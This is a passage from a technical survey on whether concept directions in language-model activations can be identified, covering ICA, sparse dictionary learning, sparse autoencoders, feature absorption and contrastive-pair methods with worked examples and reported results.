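A linear example shows how this dependence helps. Let both concepts be Gaussian, so that ordinary ICA fails. In news articles both have variance 1, while in forum posts the variance of French is 4 and that of formality is still 1. The covariance matrices of h are

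[[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and [[4.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first gives [[4, −2.25], [0, 1]]. The only directions that this matrix does not turn are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the two writing directions. If both variances had risen to 4, the product would have been four times the identity matrix, which turns no direction, and the forum posts would not have helped identify the writing directions. Identifying them this way therefore requires the concepts to respond differently to the auxiliary variable.

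The theorems describe what happens with unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that practitioners cannot use them to work out how large a sample they need. Researchers also have to find a variable that makes the concepts independent, and the theory does not supply one.

### ICA on language-model activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied linear ICA to three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They wanted to get a first look at a model with less compute than it takes to train an SAE for every layer. For each layer, they collected a million activations from ordinary text, whitened them and ran FastICA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the rotation to make the coordinates less Gaussian.

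FastICA often failed to converge on raw activations, partly because a few tokens have extremely large ones. Under the usual rule, which requires every component to converge, only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers passed. Liu and Han rescaled every activation to length 1, which raised the number to 8. They then loosened the rule to accept layers in which 95% of the components had converged, which raised it to 10. When a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

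Rescaling divides each activation by its own length, which is a nonlinear operation, so even if h is a linear mixture of independent concepts, the rescaled activation generally isn't. Comon's theorem therefore does not apply directly to these fits, even if the original activations meet its conditions.

The directions ICA found were much less Gaussian than random directions, which were close to Gaussian, and also less Gaussian than the directions learned by public SAEs. This is unsurprising, because ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE directions also had elevated kurtosis, which is more informative because SAE training does not aim for it.

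Annotators examined 50 components from each model, chosen at random from those that had settled, to see whether people could interpret them. They labelled 142 of the 150, 127 with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about when to leave a dinner.

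These results show that many ICA components respond to recognisable patterns, but the second expert knew the original labels, and the annotators did not label random or SAE directions for comparison. Many of the patterns are also simple. More than a third of the components responded mainly to particular words, such as "after". In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

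The eight components that the annotators could not label fit the theory well. Six of them had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with 298 for the component that detects "after". If several components are close to Gaussian, ICA has little basis for choosing among rotations of them, so we have no particular reason to expect its axes to match concepts.

Liu and Han also compared methods on two tasks from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. In one, sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a category, such as world news, from only a few components. ICA performed about as well as public SAEs and better than principal component analysis (PCA). ICA and PCA both produce uncorrelated components and differ mainly in the rotation they choose, so ICA's better result suggests that non-Gaussian axes concentrate information about these categories better than axes of high variance do.

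In the perturbation task, the researchers removed the components most associated with one category and measured the effect on classifiers for that category and for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the researchers removed a small or moderate number of components, but the SAEs became competitive, and sometimes did better, when many were removed. Liu and Han caution that this score can depend heavily on the benchmark's settings.

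The two methods find partly the same directions. For each ICA component in their random sample, Liu and Han looked up the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity. The median similarity was 0.44 in GPT-2, 0.43 in Gemma and 0.42 in Qwen. With about 30,000 SAE directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, chance would produce a best match of around 0.15, so the typical match in GPT-2 is well above chance. But the weakest match in the GPT-2 sample was 0.10, no better than chance. The methods' agreement is also limited evidence that either has found the true concepts, because both favour directions that are strongly active on few tokens.

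### When concepts are correlated

Concepts in real text are rarely independent. Legal documents tend to be formal, and recipes often mention drinks. ICA cannot represent a correlation between two concepts, because whitening forces its components to be uncorrelated.

Suppose French texts tend to be formal, so that z2 = 0.5 z1 + 0.87e, where e is Laplace-distributed and independent of z1. The correlation between the concepts is then 0.5, and the activation is

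h = (a1 + 0.5 a2) z1 + 0.87 a2 e.

This is a mixture of two independent variables, z1 and e, so ICA separates them correctly. But the direction it returns for z1 is a1 + 0.5 a2, which is 17 degrees from a1. This is the same blend that the covariance with concept 1 gave earlier for correlated concepts. Adding that direction to an activation makes the text more French and raises its formality by half as much. The second direction points along a2, but its coefficient is e, the part of formality that French does not predict.

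Because we observe only h, and not z1 and z2 themselves, the influence of French on formality becomes part of the columns that ICA returns. More data of the same kind would not separate it out. Checking the output for correlations would not help either, because ordinary ICA has already set them to zero, as *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) explains. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) also notes that the ICA guarantee does not extend to correlated concepts. If we could observe z1 and z2, ICA could estimate how French influences formality. Forré explains how to do this with LiNGAM, a causal model in which variables influence one another linearly, without loops, and with independent non-Gaussian disturbances.

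ICA can work without full independence. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) shows that it can be enough for certain higher-order statistics to be zero. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, replace independence with pairwise mean independence, which requires only that knowing one concept does not change the expected value of another, though it may change how much the other varies. For instance, two concepts could both be strongly active in long technical documents, as long as the value of one did not predict the average value of the other.

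Ribot and colleagues prove that this condition generally identifies A up to scale and permutation, and that dropping even one of the pairwise requirements generally makes A unidentifiable. In their simulations, enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse. But the weaker condition still requires concepts to be uncorrelated, so it does not help with French and formality in the example above.

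It also needs the concepts' distributions to differ in shape. It is enough for their fourth cumulants, which equal excess kurtosis when the variance is 1, to all be different. Two concepts with the same Laplace distribution violate this condition, and the result fails for them. The rotated values (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2 are also mean independent, because for any given value of one, positive and negative values of the other are equally likely. These rotated values are not fully independent, so assuming full independence would rule out the rotation.

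Two other replies allow concepts to be correlated. One assumes independence only between groups of concepts, which identifies the space that each group spans but not the directions within it. The other uses an auxiliary variable, such as the known source of each text. French and formality might be correlated across a corpus because it combines French legal texts with English chat messages, yet be independent within each source. Whether concepts in language models become independent after such a split is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pairs of concepts.

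### Non-Gaussian does not mean independent

ICA returns components whether or not the data contain independent ones. Liu and Han measured the kurtosis of each component separately, so their results cannot show that the components are independent of one another.

As an artificial example, suppose two components are both zero on the same 90% of tokens and take independent Gaussian values with variance 10 on the other 10%. Each component has an overall variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 27, so both look strongly non-Gaussian. But they are highly dependent, because they are always active on the same tokens. Every rotation of the pair has the same distribution, so the axes ICA returns are arbitrary.

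The components of Liu and Han's activations cannot all share their active tokens in this way, since random directions would then be strongly non-Gaussian too. But small groups of them could, because in a mixture of many such groups a typical random direction would still look nearly Gaussian.

In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured the dependence that remains after ICA is applied to fixed 300-dimensional word vectors. They scaled the components to unit variance and computed the average product of the squares for each pair, which is 1 when the components are independent. The average was 1.93 for a component for cooked dishes and one for beer, 2.32 for components for DNA and for acids, and 0.99 for the dishes component and one for statesmen and philosophers.

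Strongly dependent components also tended to be closer in meaning. A language model compared the top words of each component with those of its most dependent partner and those of a weakly dependent one. It judged the strongly dependent pair more closely related in 69% of comparisons and the weakly dependent pair in 27%. Words such as "ribose" had large values on both the DNA and acid components, which suggests that even mean independence may fail for some pairs.

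The same calculation would work on the components from *ICA Lens* but would need a lot of data. With a million independently sampled tokens, two independent components that each have an excess kurtosis of 100 would give an average near 1, with a standard error of about 0.1. The error would be larger if tokens from the same document had similar values. An average of 1 would not prove independence, because other forms of dependence can leave it unchanged. Oyama and colleagues mention two more general measures of dependence as alternatives, mutual information and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.

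If a pair's value is well above 1, either ICA has chosen the wrong axes or the concepts are dependent. Rotating the pair and measuring again can help distinguish these cases. For two Laplace concepts turned by 45 degrees, the value starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 at the true axes. For the two components that share their active tokens, the value is 10 at every angle, so no rotation within that pair can make them independent.

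## The case for sparsity

A vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Researchers make two separate sparsity assumptions about concepts in a network. Some assume that a concept's direction is sparse, meaning it has few nonzero entries in a known basis, such as the network's neurons. Others assume that each activation is sparse, meaning it combines only a few directions from an unknown dictionary. Neither assumption implies the other. In the two-concept example, the direction a2 = (0.6, 0.8) has no zero entries, but the activation for a formal text with a value of zero for French uses only that one direction.

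### Finding a sparse direction from its effects

Suppose a researcher knows the Jacobian J, has measured the effect y = Jv of an unknown steering vector v, and wants to find v. If J has a null space, infinitely many vectors fit. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggested choosing the one with the fewest nonzero entries, but finding it generally requires an impractically long search. The usual substitute is ℓ1 minimisation, which picks the fitting vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

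For example, let v have three entries and let J have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every vector of the form (t, t, 1 − t) has the effect (1, 1). The ℓ1 norm of such a vector is 2|t| + |1 − t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the method returns (0, 0, 1). If the true vector were (1, 1, 0), which has the same effect, this answer would be wrong, just as (0, 0.8) was wrong for a2.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, gave a condition under which the method recovers every sufficiently sparse vector. For a matrix F, let δ_S be the smallest number such that

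(1 − δ_S)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Fc‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖c‖²

for every vector c with at most S nonzero entries. A matrix with small δ_S nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, which is why the condition became known as the restricted isometry property. If δ_2S is below 1, no two vectors with S nonzero entries can have the same effect. Their difference would have at most 2S nonzero entries, and F would have to shrink it to zero. If δ_S + δ_2S + δ_3S is below 1/4, ℓ1 minimisation is certain to find the right one.

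According to Shi and colleagues, suitable random matrices achieve this with a number of measurements of order s log(d/s), where s is the number of nonzero entries. For s = 10 and d = 4,096, that is 10 × ln(409.6), or about 60 times a constant, far fewer than 4,096. But the constant matters. With half as many measurements as entries, Candes and Tao could prove recovery only when at most 0.023% of the entries are nonzero. For d = 4,096, that is less than one entry. In their experiments the method kept working up to about 17%, or roughly 700 entries, and they describe their bounds as overly pessimistic. In *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (2004), they showed that random measurements also accurately recover a vector without exact zeros if its sorted entries shrink quickly enough.

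A Jacobian is not a random matrix, so it may not meet the condition, which requires its columns to have similar lengths and every small set of them to be close to perpendicular. Two neurons with the same effect on the output violate it. On the second toy prompt, where J = (1, 1), the vectors (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4) both raise the output by 1.4 and have the same ℓ1 norm, as does every mixture of them, so the method can't single one out. Verifying the condition by brute force for s = 10 and d = 4,096 would require checking more than 10⁵³ sets of 20 columns. Refuting it is easier, because one set that violates it is enough, and a computer can check all 8.4 million pairs. Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of 57 for the effective rank of Llama's Jacobian is doubtful, but if it were right, a single prompt would supply slightly fewer than the roughly 60 measurements needed even with a constant of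 1.

We also have little reason to expect concepts to be sparse in the neuron basis. As at the last layer, one could rotate every activation between a transformer's layers and adjust the surrounding weights without changing any output. This rotation would typically turn a direction with ten nonzero entries into one with 4,096. The model's behaviour therefore gives us no reason to prefer the original coordinates, although the training procedure might. Sparsity is more plausible for the neurons inside a feedforward block, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Many of those neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this could happen even if each concept used only a few neurons. If 100,000 concepts each used ten of 4,096 neurons, the average neuron would respond to about 244 concepts.

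A researcher could instead assume that the steering vector is sparse in a learned dictionary. That assumption might be more plausible, but it requires the right dictionary.

### Sparse activations

Suppose each text in the two-concept example is either French or formal to some degree, but never both. Every activation is then a multiple of a1 or a2, so the data lie on two lines through zero, and plotting them reveals the writing directions.

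The axes turned by 45 degrees also fit these data, but they need more nonzero coefficients. An activation equal to a1 has concept values (1, 0), which become (0.71, −0.71) on the turned axes, so it needs two nonzero coefficients instead of one. If all directions have length 1, the ℓ1 norm of its code also rises, from 1 in the true dictionary to 1.34 in the turned one. The same is true of a2. Minimising either the number of nonzero coefficients or the ℓ1 norm therefore favours the true directions.

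This argument doesn't need independence. Two concepts that never occur together are strongly dependent, because when one is active the other must be zero. The argument also works when French and formality are positively correlated, as they were when ICA returned a1 + 0.5 a2. If concept values are never negative, texts with both concepts fill the wedge between the two lines, and the lines remain visible as its edges. This requires some texts that are French but not formal, and others that are formal but not French.

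### When is the dictionary unique?

When each token has one active concept, the proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose a second dictionary also explains every activation with a single direction. An activation along a1 must be a multiple of some direction in the second dictionary, so that dictionary contains a direction along a1. By the same reasoning, it contains one along a2. These directions differ because a1 and a2 aren't parallel. If both dictionaries have two directions, they therefore agree up to scale and permutation.

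Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extended this to k active concepts. They assume that no two codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activation. This assumption, called the spark condition, is equivalent to any 2k directions being linearly independent. Tokens with the same k active concepts lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and the proof shows that the arrangement of these subspaces determines the directions. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, had proved a similar result that also required conditions on the competing dictionary and its codes. Hillar and Sommer removed those conditions.

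These theorems require enough data from every possible set of k concepts. At k + 1 random activations per set, a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 32 active at a time would need more than 10⁸¹ activations. That number is sufficient rather than necessary, but no real dataset meets these conditions.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, needed far less data to recover a square dictionary, which has d directions in d dimensions. Their argument uses each concept's list of values across all tokens. Suppose French and formality are independently active on 1% of 10,000 tokens each. Each concept's list has about 100 nonzero entries, but a blend of the two has about 199, because it is nonzero wherever either concept is active. The sparsest lists that a linear readout can produce are therefore the true ones. This holds with high probability when the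 number of activations is at least a constant times d log d, which for d = 768 is about 5,100 times that constant.

Spielman and colleagues also turned the argument into an algorithm that solves a series of ℓ1 problems. It provably recovers the dictionary if the average number of active concepts is at most of order √d, which is about 28 for d = 768, up to a constant. It needs on the order of d² log² d activations, more than uniqueness alone requires. The proofs reduce the amount of data needed by assuming that concepts become active independently of one another. They also assume noiseless activations and no more concepts than dimensions, whereas people use SAEs because they expect more concepts than dimensions.

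### How many concepts can be active at once?

As the earlier example with technical texts showed, an activation's code may be ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs a dictionary that admits a second, equally sparse encoder, whereas *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that codes are unique if the dictionary has a suitable structure. The simplest guarantee for an ordinary dictionary uses its coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. Codes with at most K nonzero entries are unique if

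μ < 1/(2K − 1).

If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would give nonzero weight to at most 2K directions, and the weighted sum of those directions would be zero. We can scale the difference so that its largest weight in absolute value is 1. The other directions, of which there are at most 2K − 1, would then have to cancel the direction with that weight completely. But each overlaps with it by at most μ and has a weight of at most 1 in absolute value, so together they can cancel at most (2K − 1)μ of it. This is less than 1, so the sum can't be zero.

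Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when directions outnumber dimensions. For N directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √[(N − d)/(d(N − 1))].

With d = 768 and N = 4,096, the Welch bound puts the largest overlap at 0.0325 or more, so 2K − 1 must be below 30.7 and K can be at most 15. Few dictionaries come close to this bound. In a random dictionary of the same size, the largest overlap would be around 0.19, and the guarantee would cover only three active directions. Actual SAEs use more active directions than the guarantee allows. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the 768-dimensional Pythia-160M with 24,576 directions, 32 of them active at a time. For a dictionary of that size, the coherence guarantee can cover at most 14 active directions.

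An SAE that exceeds the limit may still have unique codes, because the argument assumes the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and they all add up in the same direction. For K = 32 and the ideal coherence of 0.0325, the 63 other directions could then cancel up to 2.05 times the remaining one. In a random dictionary, a typical overlap is 0.036 and can have either sign, so 63 of them usually add up to only about 0.29.

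Restricted isometry is a weaker condition, which requires d to exceed a constant times K log(N/K). For the Pythia SAEs, K log(N/K) is about 213, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below 3.6. The spark condition is weaker still. Any 768 directions in a random dictionary are almost surely linearly independent, so codes with up to 384 active directions are unique. But this guarantee has no margin for noise, and finding the code could require an exhaustive search.

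Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured how closely real dictionaries satisfy the coherence condition, using a dot product adjusted to the data. Their stability score is the highest quantile of overlaps and activity levels at which the condition holds, and the ideal is 100%. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, SAEs with 50 active directions scored 39%, while the paper's own design scored 99.8%. That design activates a direction only when the response to it passes a learned positive or negative threshold. Individual neurons, treated as directions, generally scored lower than public SAEs.

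These scores do not establish uniqueness. With 50 active directions, the theorem requires every pair to have an overlap below 1/99. Under the ordinary dot product, about 37% of pairs of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would already meet that limit, so a score of 39% may reflect little effect of training. Even a score of 99.8% would fall short, because in a dictionary of 16,384 directions about 270,000 pairs would still exceed the limit.

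### What sparse autoencoders can recover

A standard SAE's encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. This is faster than searching for the sparsest code, but it limits what the encoder can separate. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different decoders need to read k active concepts. The number grows nearly as k² for a single linear map and as k times a logarithm for sparse optimisation. A ReLU can remove some of the interference that a linear map leaves, but how much depends on the data.

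Cui and colleagues analysed a simplified SAE that uses the same directions for reading and writing and has no bias or sparsity penalty. In one example, three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two concepts largely cancel. An SAE with exactly the right directions computes the values as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it gives the first concept the highest value although the second is the most active.

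They proved that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error for certain regular arrangements of directions. As the probability that a concept is inactive approaches 1, the true directions become the only minimum and the values also become correct. Their conclusion that SAEs fail outside this limit is thus partly about values, which matter less here than directions. But outside the limit, they did not prove that the true directions are the only minimum.

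People use SAEs in conditions far from this limit, which requires that tokens almost never have more than one active concept. With 4,096 independent concepts, each would have to be active on far fewer than one token in 4,096. The theorem also assumes that no two directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can satisfy this, which is 1,536 for d = 768. The directions a1 and a2 violate the assumption because their dot product is 0.6.

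In a test with 200 synthetic concepts in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each SAE unit responded to fewer concepts as the data became sparser. This trend fits the theorem, but responding to fewer concepts is a weaker criterion than recovery. They also gave some dimensions more weight in the reconstruction error, which raised an automated interpretability score on Pythia-160M by an average of 3.8 percentage points. That score measures how well a short description predicts when a unit is active, not whether the unit matches a true direction.

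*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training algorithm can find the directions. The algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts each unit's bias so that the unit is active on a chosen share of tokens. The theorem covers a simplified version in which the bias stays fixed. It assumes that the true directions are random and that each token has a small, bounded number of active concepts with nonnegative values. If the SAE is wide enough, then for every concept at least one unit comes arbitrarily close to the concept's direction after a fixed number of steps.

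The theorem also limits how often concepts may occur together. Among the tokens with one concept, the share that also have any other given concept must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of concepts. For 4,096 concepts, 1/√n is 1/64, or 1.6%, so the guarantee would not hold if even 5% of French texts were formal. The threshold seems to be real for this algorithm, since in simulations with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, the share of recovered concepts dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/16 (1/√256).

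The width requirement, by contrast, is much too strict. If each token has three equally strong concepts and each unit is active on 1% of tokens, the theorem requires roughly a million units per concept. Chen and colleagues' experiments on width used at most three units per concept. The proof treats units as if they learned independently, so it needs enough randomly initialized units that at least one starts near each concept. In practice, once a unit has learned a concept, the reconstruction error no longer includes that concept, and the remaining units tend to learn other concepts.

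### Concepts that occur only together

Suppose every formal text in a sample is French, but not every French text is formal. With both concepts at strength 1, the sample contains two kinds of activation, a1 and a1 + a2 = (1.6, 0.8). The true dictionary uses one coefficient for the first kind and two for the second, with ℓ1 norms of 1 and 2. If we replace a2 with the unit vector along a1 + a2, each activation needs only one coefficient, and the ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.79 (the length of a1 + a2). The wrong dictionary is therefore sparser by both measures.

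In the dictionary with the lower sparsity penalty, the French direction is correct, but its coefficient is zero on formal French texts because they have their own direction. This effect is called feature absorption. As Dorrell (2026) recounts in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Chanin and colleagues observed in 2024 that an SAE feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

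The uniqueness theorems do not cover this case, because they require data from every set of active concepts, and here every formal text is also French. More texts of the same two kinds would not help a method that seeks sparse codes, but comparing texts that differ only in formality would help, because subtracting a1 from a1 + a2 gives a2.

Extra width causes a related problem even when all combinations occur. If we add some formal texts that aren't French, the true dictionary becomes identifiable. But if the SAE also has room for a third direction, placing it along a1 + a2 lowers the ℓ1 penalty for a formal French text from 2 to 1.79 without raising it for any other text. Dorrell shows that adding such directions continues to lower the ℓ1 objective. In a sufficiently wide dictionary, an optimal solution can use a separate direction for each datapoint, or for each group of datapoints on the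 same ray. The ℓ1 norm therefore favours the true concepts over a rotation of them only if something else limits the number of directions.

Dorrell also derived a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. It compares the angle between two features with the range of values that one takes while the other is off. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, its range while "dog" is off is the single value zero. The pair then fails the condition unless the two directions coincide. An optimal dictionary can avoid this by dividing "dog" into breeds, or by restricting it to dogs that no other feature covers.

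A public SAE trained on GPT-2 Small fits this account. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features and found no violations on the kind of web text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia, on code and at other layers. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes an ideal encoder. Still, if an SAE contains no pair like "dog" and "labrador", the ℓ1 penalty may be why, so the missing pair is no evidence that the model represents breeds without a general concept of dogs.

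### Good reconstruction without recovery

Absorption is a failure of the objective, but training may also fail to reach the optimum. Plascencia (2026) tested this on synthetic data in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, following a protocol Lionel Levine had published as an open problem. The aim was to map where SAEs recover the true dictionary and where they merge concepts that occur together.

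The data contained 256 concepts with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each concept was active with probability 1/32, so about eight were active at once, and active concepts took values between 1 and 2. The concepts formed 128 pairs, and in a varying share of these, one concept could be active only when the other was. Plascencia trained SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty and counted the dictionary as recovered if every concept had its own learned direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the true one.

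None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none merged a pair. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but in every setting an average of at most 3.6% of concepts had a matching direction. The median concept's best match had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. Their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true codes.

Longer training and a different optimiser made little difference. Doubling the number of updates in the best-aligned setting raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches as is usual in practice, also produced no recoveries or mergers. Absorption cannot explain the poor results, because they were just as poor when no concept depended on another. Doubling the number of learned directions helped most, but raised the share of matched concepts only from 0.1% to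 3.6%.

The spark condition would allow up to 32 active concepts here, so the codes are unique in principle, but a ReLU encoder may be unable to compute them. If it reads each concept along that concept's own direction, the eight active concepts add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54 to every reading. A threshold of 1 would then wrongly activate about eight of the 248 inactive concepts. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, with three active concepts in 48 dimensions, an equivalent threshold would wrongly activate about one inactive concept. An encoder with separately learned reading directions could do better, but this calculation may explain why the two experiments had such different results.

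Plascencia does not identify the cause, which could be the encoder, the finite sample or the path of the optimisation. One proposed next step is a comparison with exact sparse coding, which replaces the encoder with a search for the best code. If that search recovered the true directions, the encoder would be the likely cause.

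## The case for comparing inputs that differ in a few concepts

Sparse coding can blend two concepts when one never occurs without the other. Comparing two texts that differ in only one of those concepts avoids this problem. Researchers use such contrastive pairs to compute steering vectors, and the pairs give the right direction when the model encodes concepts linearly.

### Subtracting one activation from another

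Let two texts have activations h = Az + b and h′ = Az′ + b, where b is a constant offset. Then

h′ − h = A(z′ − z).

Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels the offset and the contribution of every concept with the same value in both texts. If only concept k changes, by an amount λ, the difference is λ times column k of A, so it gives the concept's writing direction up to length and sign. In the two-concept example, suppose someone translates a formal English text into equally formal French. The concept values change from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the activation changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 0.8). The difference between the activations is (1, 0), which is a1.

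This argument doesn't need the concepts to be independent or sparse, and it still holds if the network represents more than d of them. The correlation between French and formality across the corpus, which led ICA to return a1 + 0.5 a2, doesn't cause that error here if each pair keeps formality fixed. But someone has to ensure that only the intended concepts differ within each pair, without being able to observe z.

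Real pairs of inputs rarely differ in only one concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which share a shape and an object but differ in three other concepts. Translating a sentence into French can also change more than its language, because a writer in French must choose between a familiar and a polite word for "you".

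If the translation also raises formality by one, the difference is a1 + a2 = (1.6, 0.8), which is 27 degrees from a1. If it lowers formality by one, the difference is (0.4, −0.8), which is 63 degrees from a1. Averaging over many pairs removes such unintended changes only if they cancel out, as with the group averages discussed earlier.

### Learning from pairs with several changes

An earlier workshop presentation, *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, describes pairs that differ in a single concept as hard to obtain. Joshi and colleagues therefore try to recover the individual directions from pairs in which several unknown concepts change. They adapt a model of paired data that Locatello and colleagues proposed in 2020. Other theorists had since studied both pairs related by sparse perturbations and sparse interventions on systems that change over time.

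In the model, each pair has its own unknown set S of changed concepts. V is the set of all concepts that change in at least one pair. The difference between a pair's activations depends only on the columns of A for concepts in V. These columns must be linearly independent, so V can contain at most d concepts, but the network may represent any number of other concepts.

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes these differences as its input. Its encoder multiplies a difference by a matrix to get |V| numbers, called the code, and its decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix to rebuild the difference. Both have constant offsets. Without a ReLU, the code's entries can be negative, which is necessary if concepts can decrease as well as increase. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries per code at or below a limit β. Since that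 count has no useful gradient, the implementation limits the code's ℓ1 norm instead. It normalises the decoder's columns because otherwise training could satisfy the limit by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Proposition 1 shows that without the limit, reconstruction recovers the decoder's columns only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, just as in the original unmixing problem. Suppose the encoding is linear, the columns for V are linearly independent, and the changes span all |V| dimensions. Let A now contain only the columns for V. The true columns rebuild every difference perfectly, so any optimal encoder R and decoder Q must do so too. Then QRAδ = Aδ for |V| linearly independent changes δ, so QRA = A. It follows that RA is invertible and Q = AL, where L is the inverse of RA.

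Joshi and colleagues show why this isn't enough for steering. Column k of the decoder is a weighted sum of all the true columns, with weights from L, so adding it to an activation can change every concept in V. In the two-concept example, a decoder column could be (1.13, 0.57), and adding it would raise French and formality by 0.71 each. Undoing L would require single-concept pairs for every concept, and the method was meant to avoid needing them.

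### How the sparsity limit rules out blends

Proposition 2 shows that concepts can again be recovered up to scale and permutation if β is set to the true average number of changes per pair and two conditions hold. First, for any concept k, every other concept must change in at least one of the pairs that leave k unchanged. Second, among pairs that change the same concepts, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously, so that a blend of several changes is almost never exactly zero.

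Suppose a third of pairs change only French, a third only formality and a third both. With the true directions, the average number of nonzero codes per pair is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33. If the code for French measured a blend of the two changes, it would be nonzero in every pair. The code for formality would still be nonzero in two thirds of pairs, so the average would rise to 1.67.

The general proof, from a 2023 paper by Lachapelle and colleagues, works the same way. Each learned code can be matched with a different true concept that it contains, and is nonzero whenever that concept changes. If the code also contains a second concept, it is nonzero in some pairs where the first stays fixed. Any representation that blends concepts therefore has more nonzero codes across the pairs than the true one. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) also uses changes in concepts to identify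 them, and proves that they can be recovered up to permutation and a separate invertible transformation of each concept.

The condition on sizes matters because many concepts researchers study are binary. Suppose every change has size one, and French rises whenever formality falls in the pairs that change both. The three possible differences are then a1, a2 and a1 − a2. A dictionary containing a1 and a1 − a2 needs one, two and one nonzero codes for them, an average of 1.33, which is the same as the true dictionary's.

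The ℓ1 norm makes the problem worse in this example. With all directions scaled to length 1, the average norm is 1.33 for the true dictionary and 1.26 for the wrong one, so a limit of 1.3 would exclude the true dictionary and allow the wrong one. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this case because it concerns the number of nonzero codes, while the training procedure limits the ℓ1 norm.

### What the experiments test

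Joshi and colleagues tested the SSAE on synthetic data, where the true changes are known. They drew the sizes of the changes from a uniform distribution, as the theorem allows, and mixed the changes with a dense matrix. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned quantity with a different true one to maximise the average absolute correlation. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed at once, the SSAE scored 0.993, compared with 0.769 for an otherwise identical autoencoder without the sparsity limit.

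There are no true values to compare with for language models. Joshi and colleagues explain on their workshop poster that the MCC in this case compares the decoders of two learned models, so it measures agreement between training runs. An earlier version of the paper gives these scores for last-layer activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the results of repeating the test after multiplying every activation by a dense invertible matrix.

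| Pairs | Varying concepts | Most changes per pair | SSAE | No sparsity limit | SSAE, after mixing | No sparsity limit, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| Masculine to feminine | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Language and gender | 2 | 2 | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.796 |
| English to French or to German | 2 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.630 |
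| Shape, colour and object | 135 | 3 | 0.906 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.546 |
| False to true answers (TruthfulQA) | 1 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.751 |

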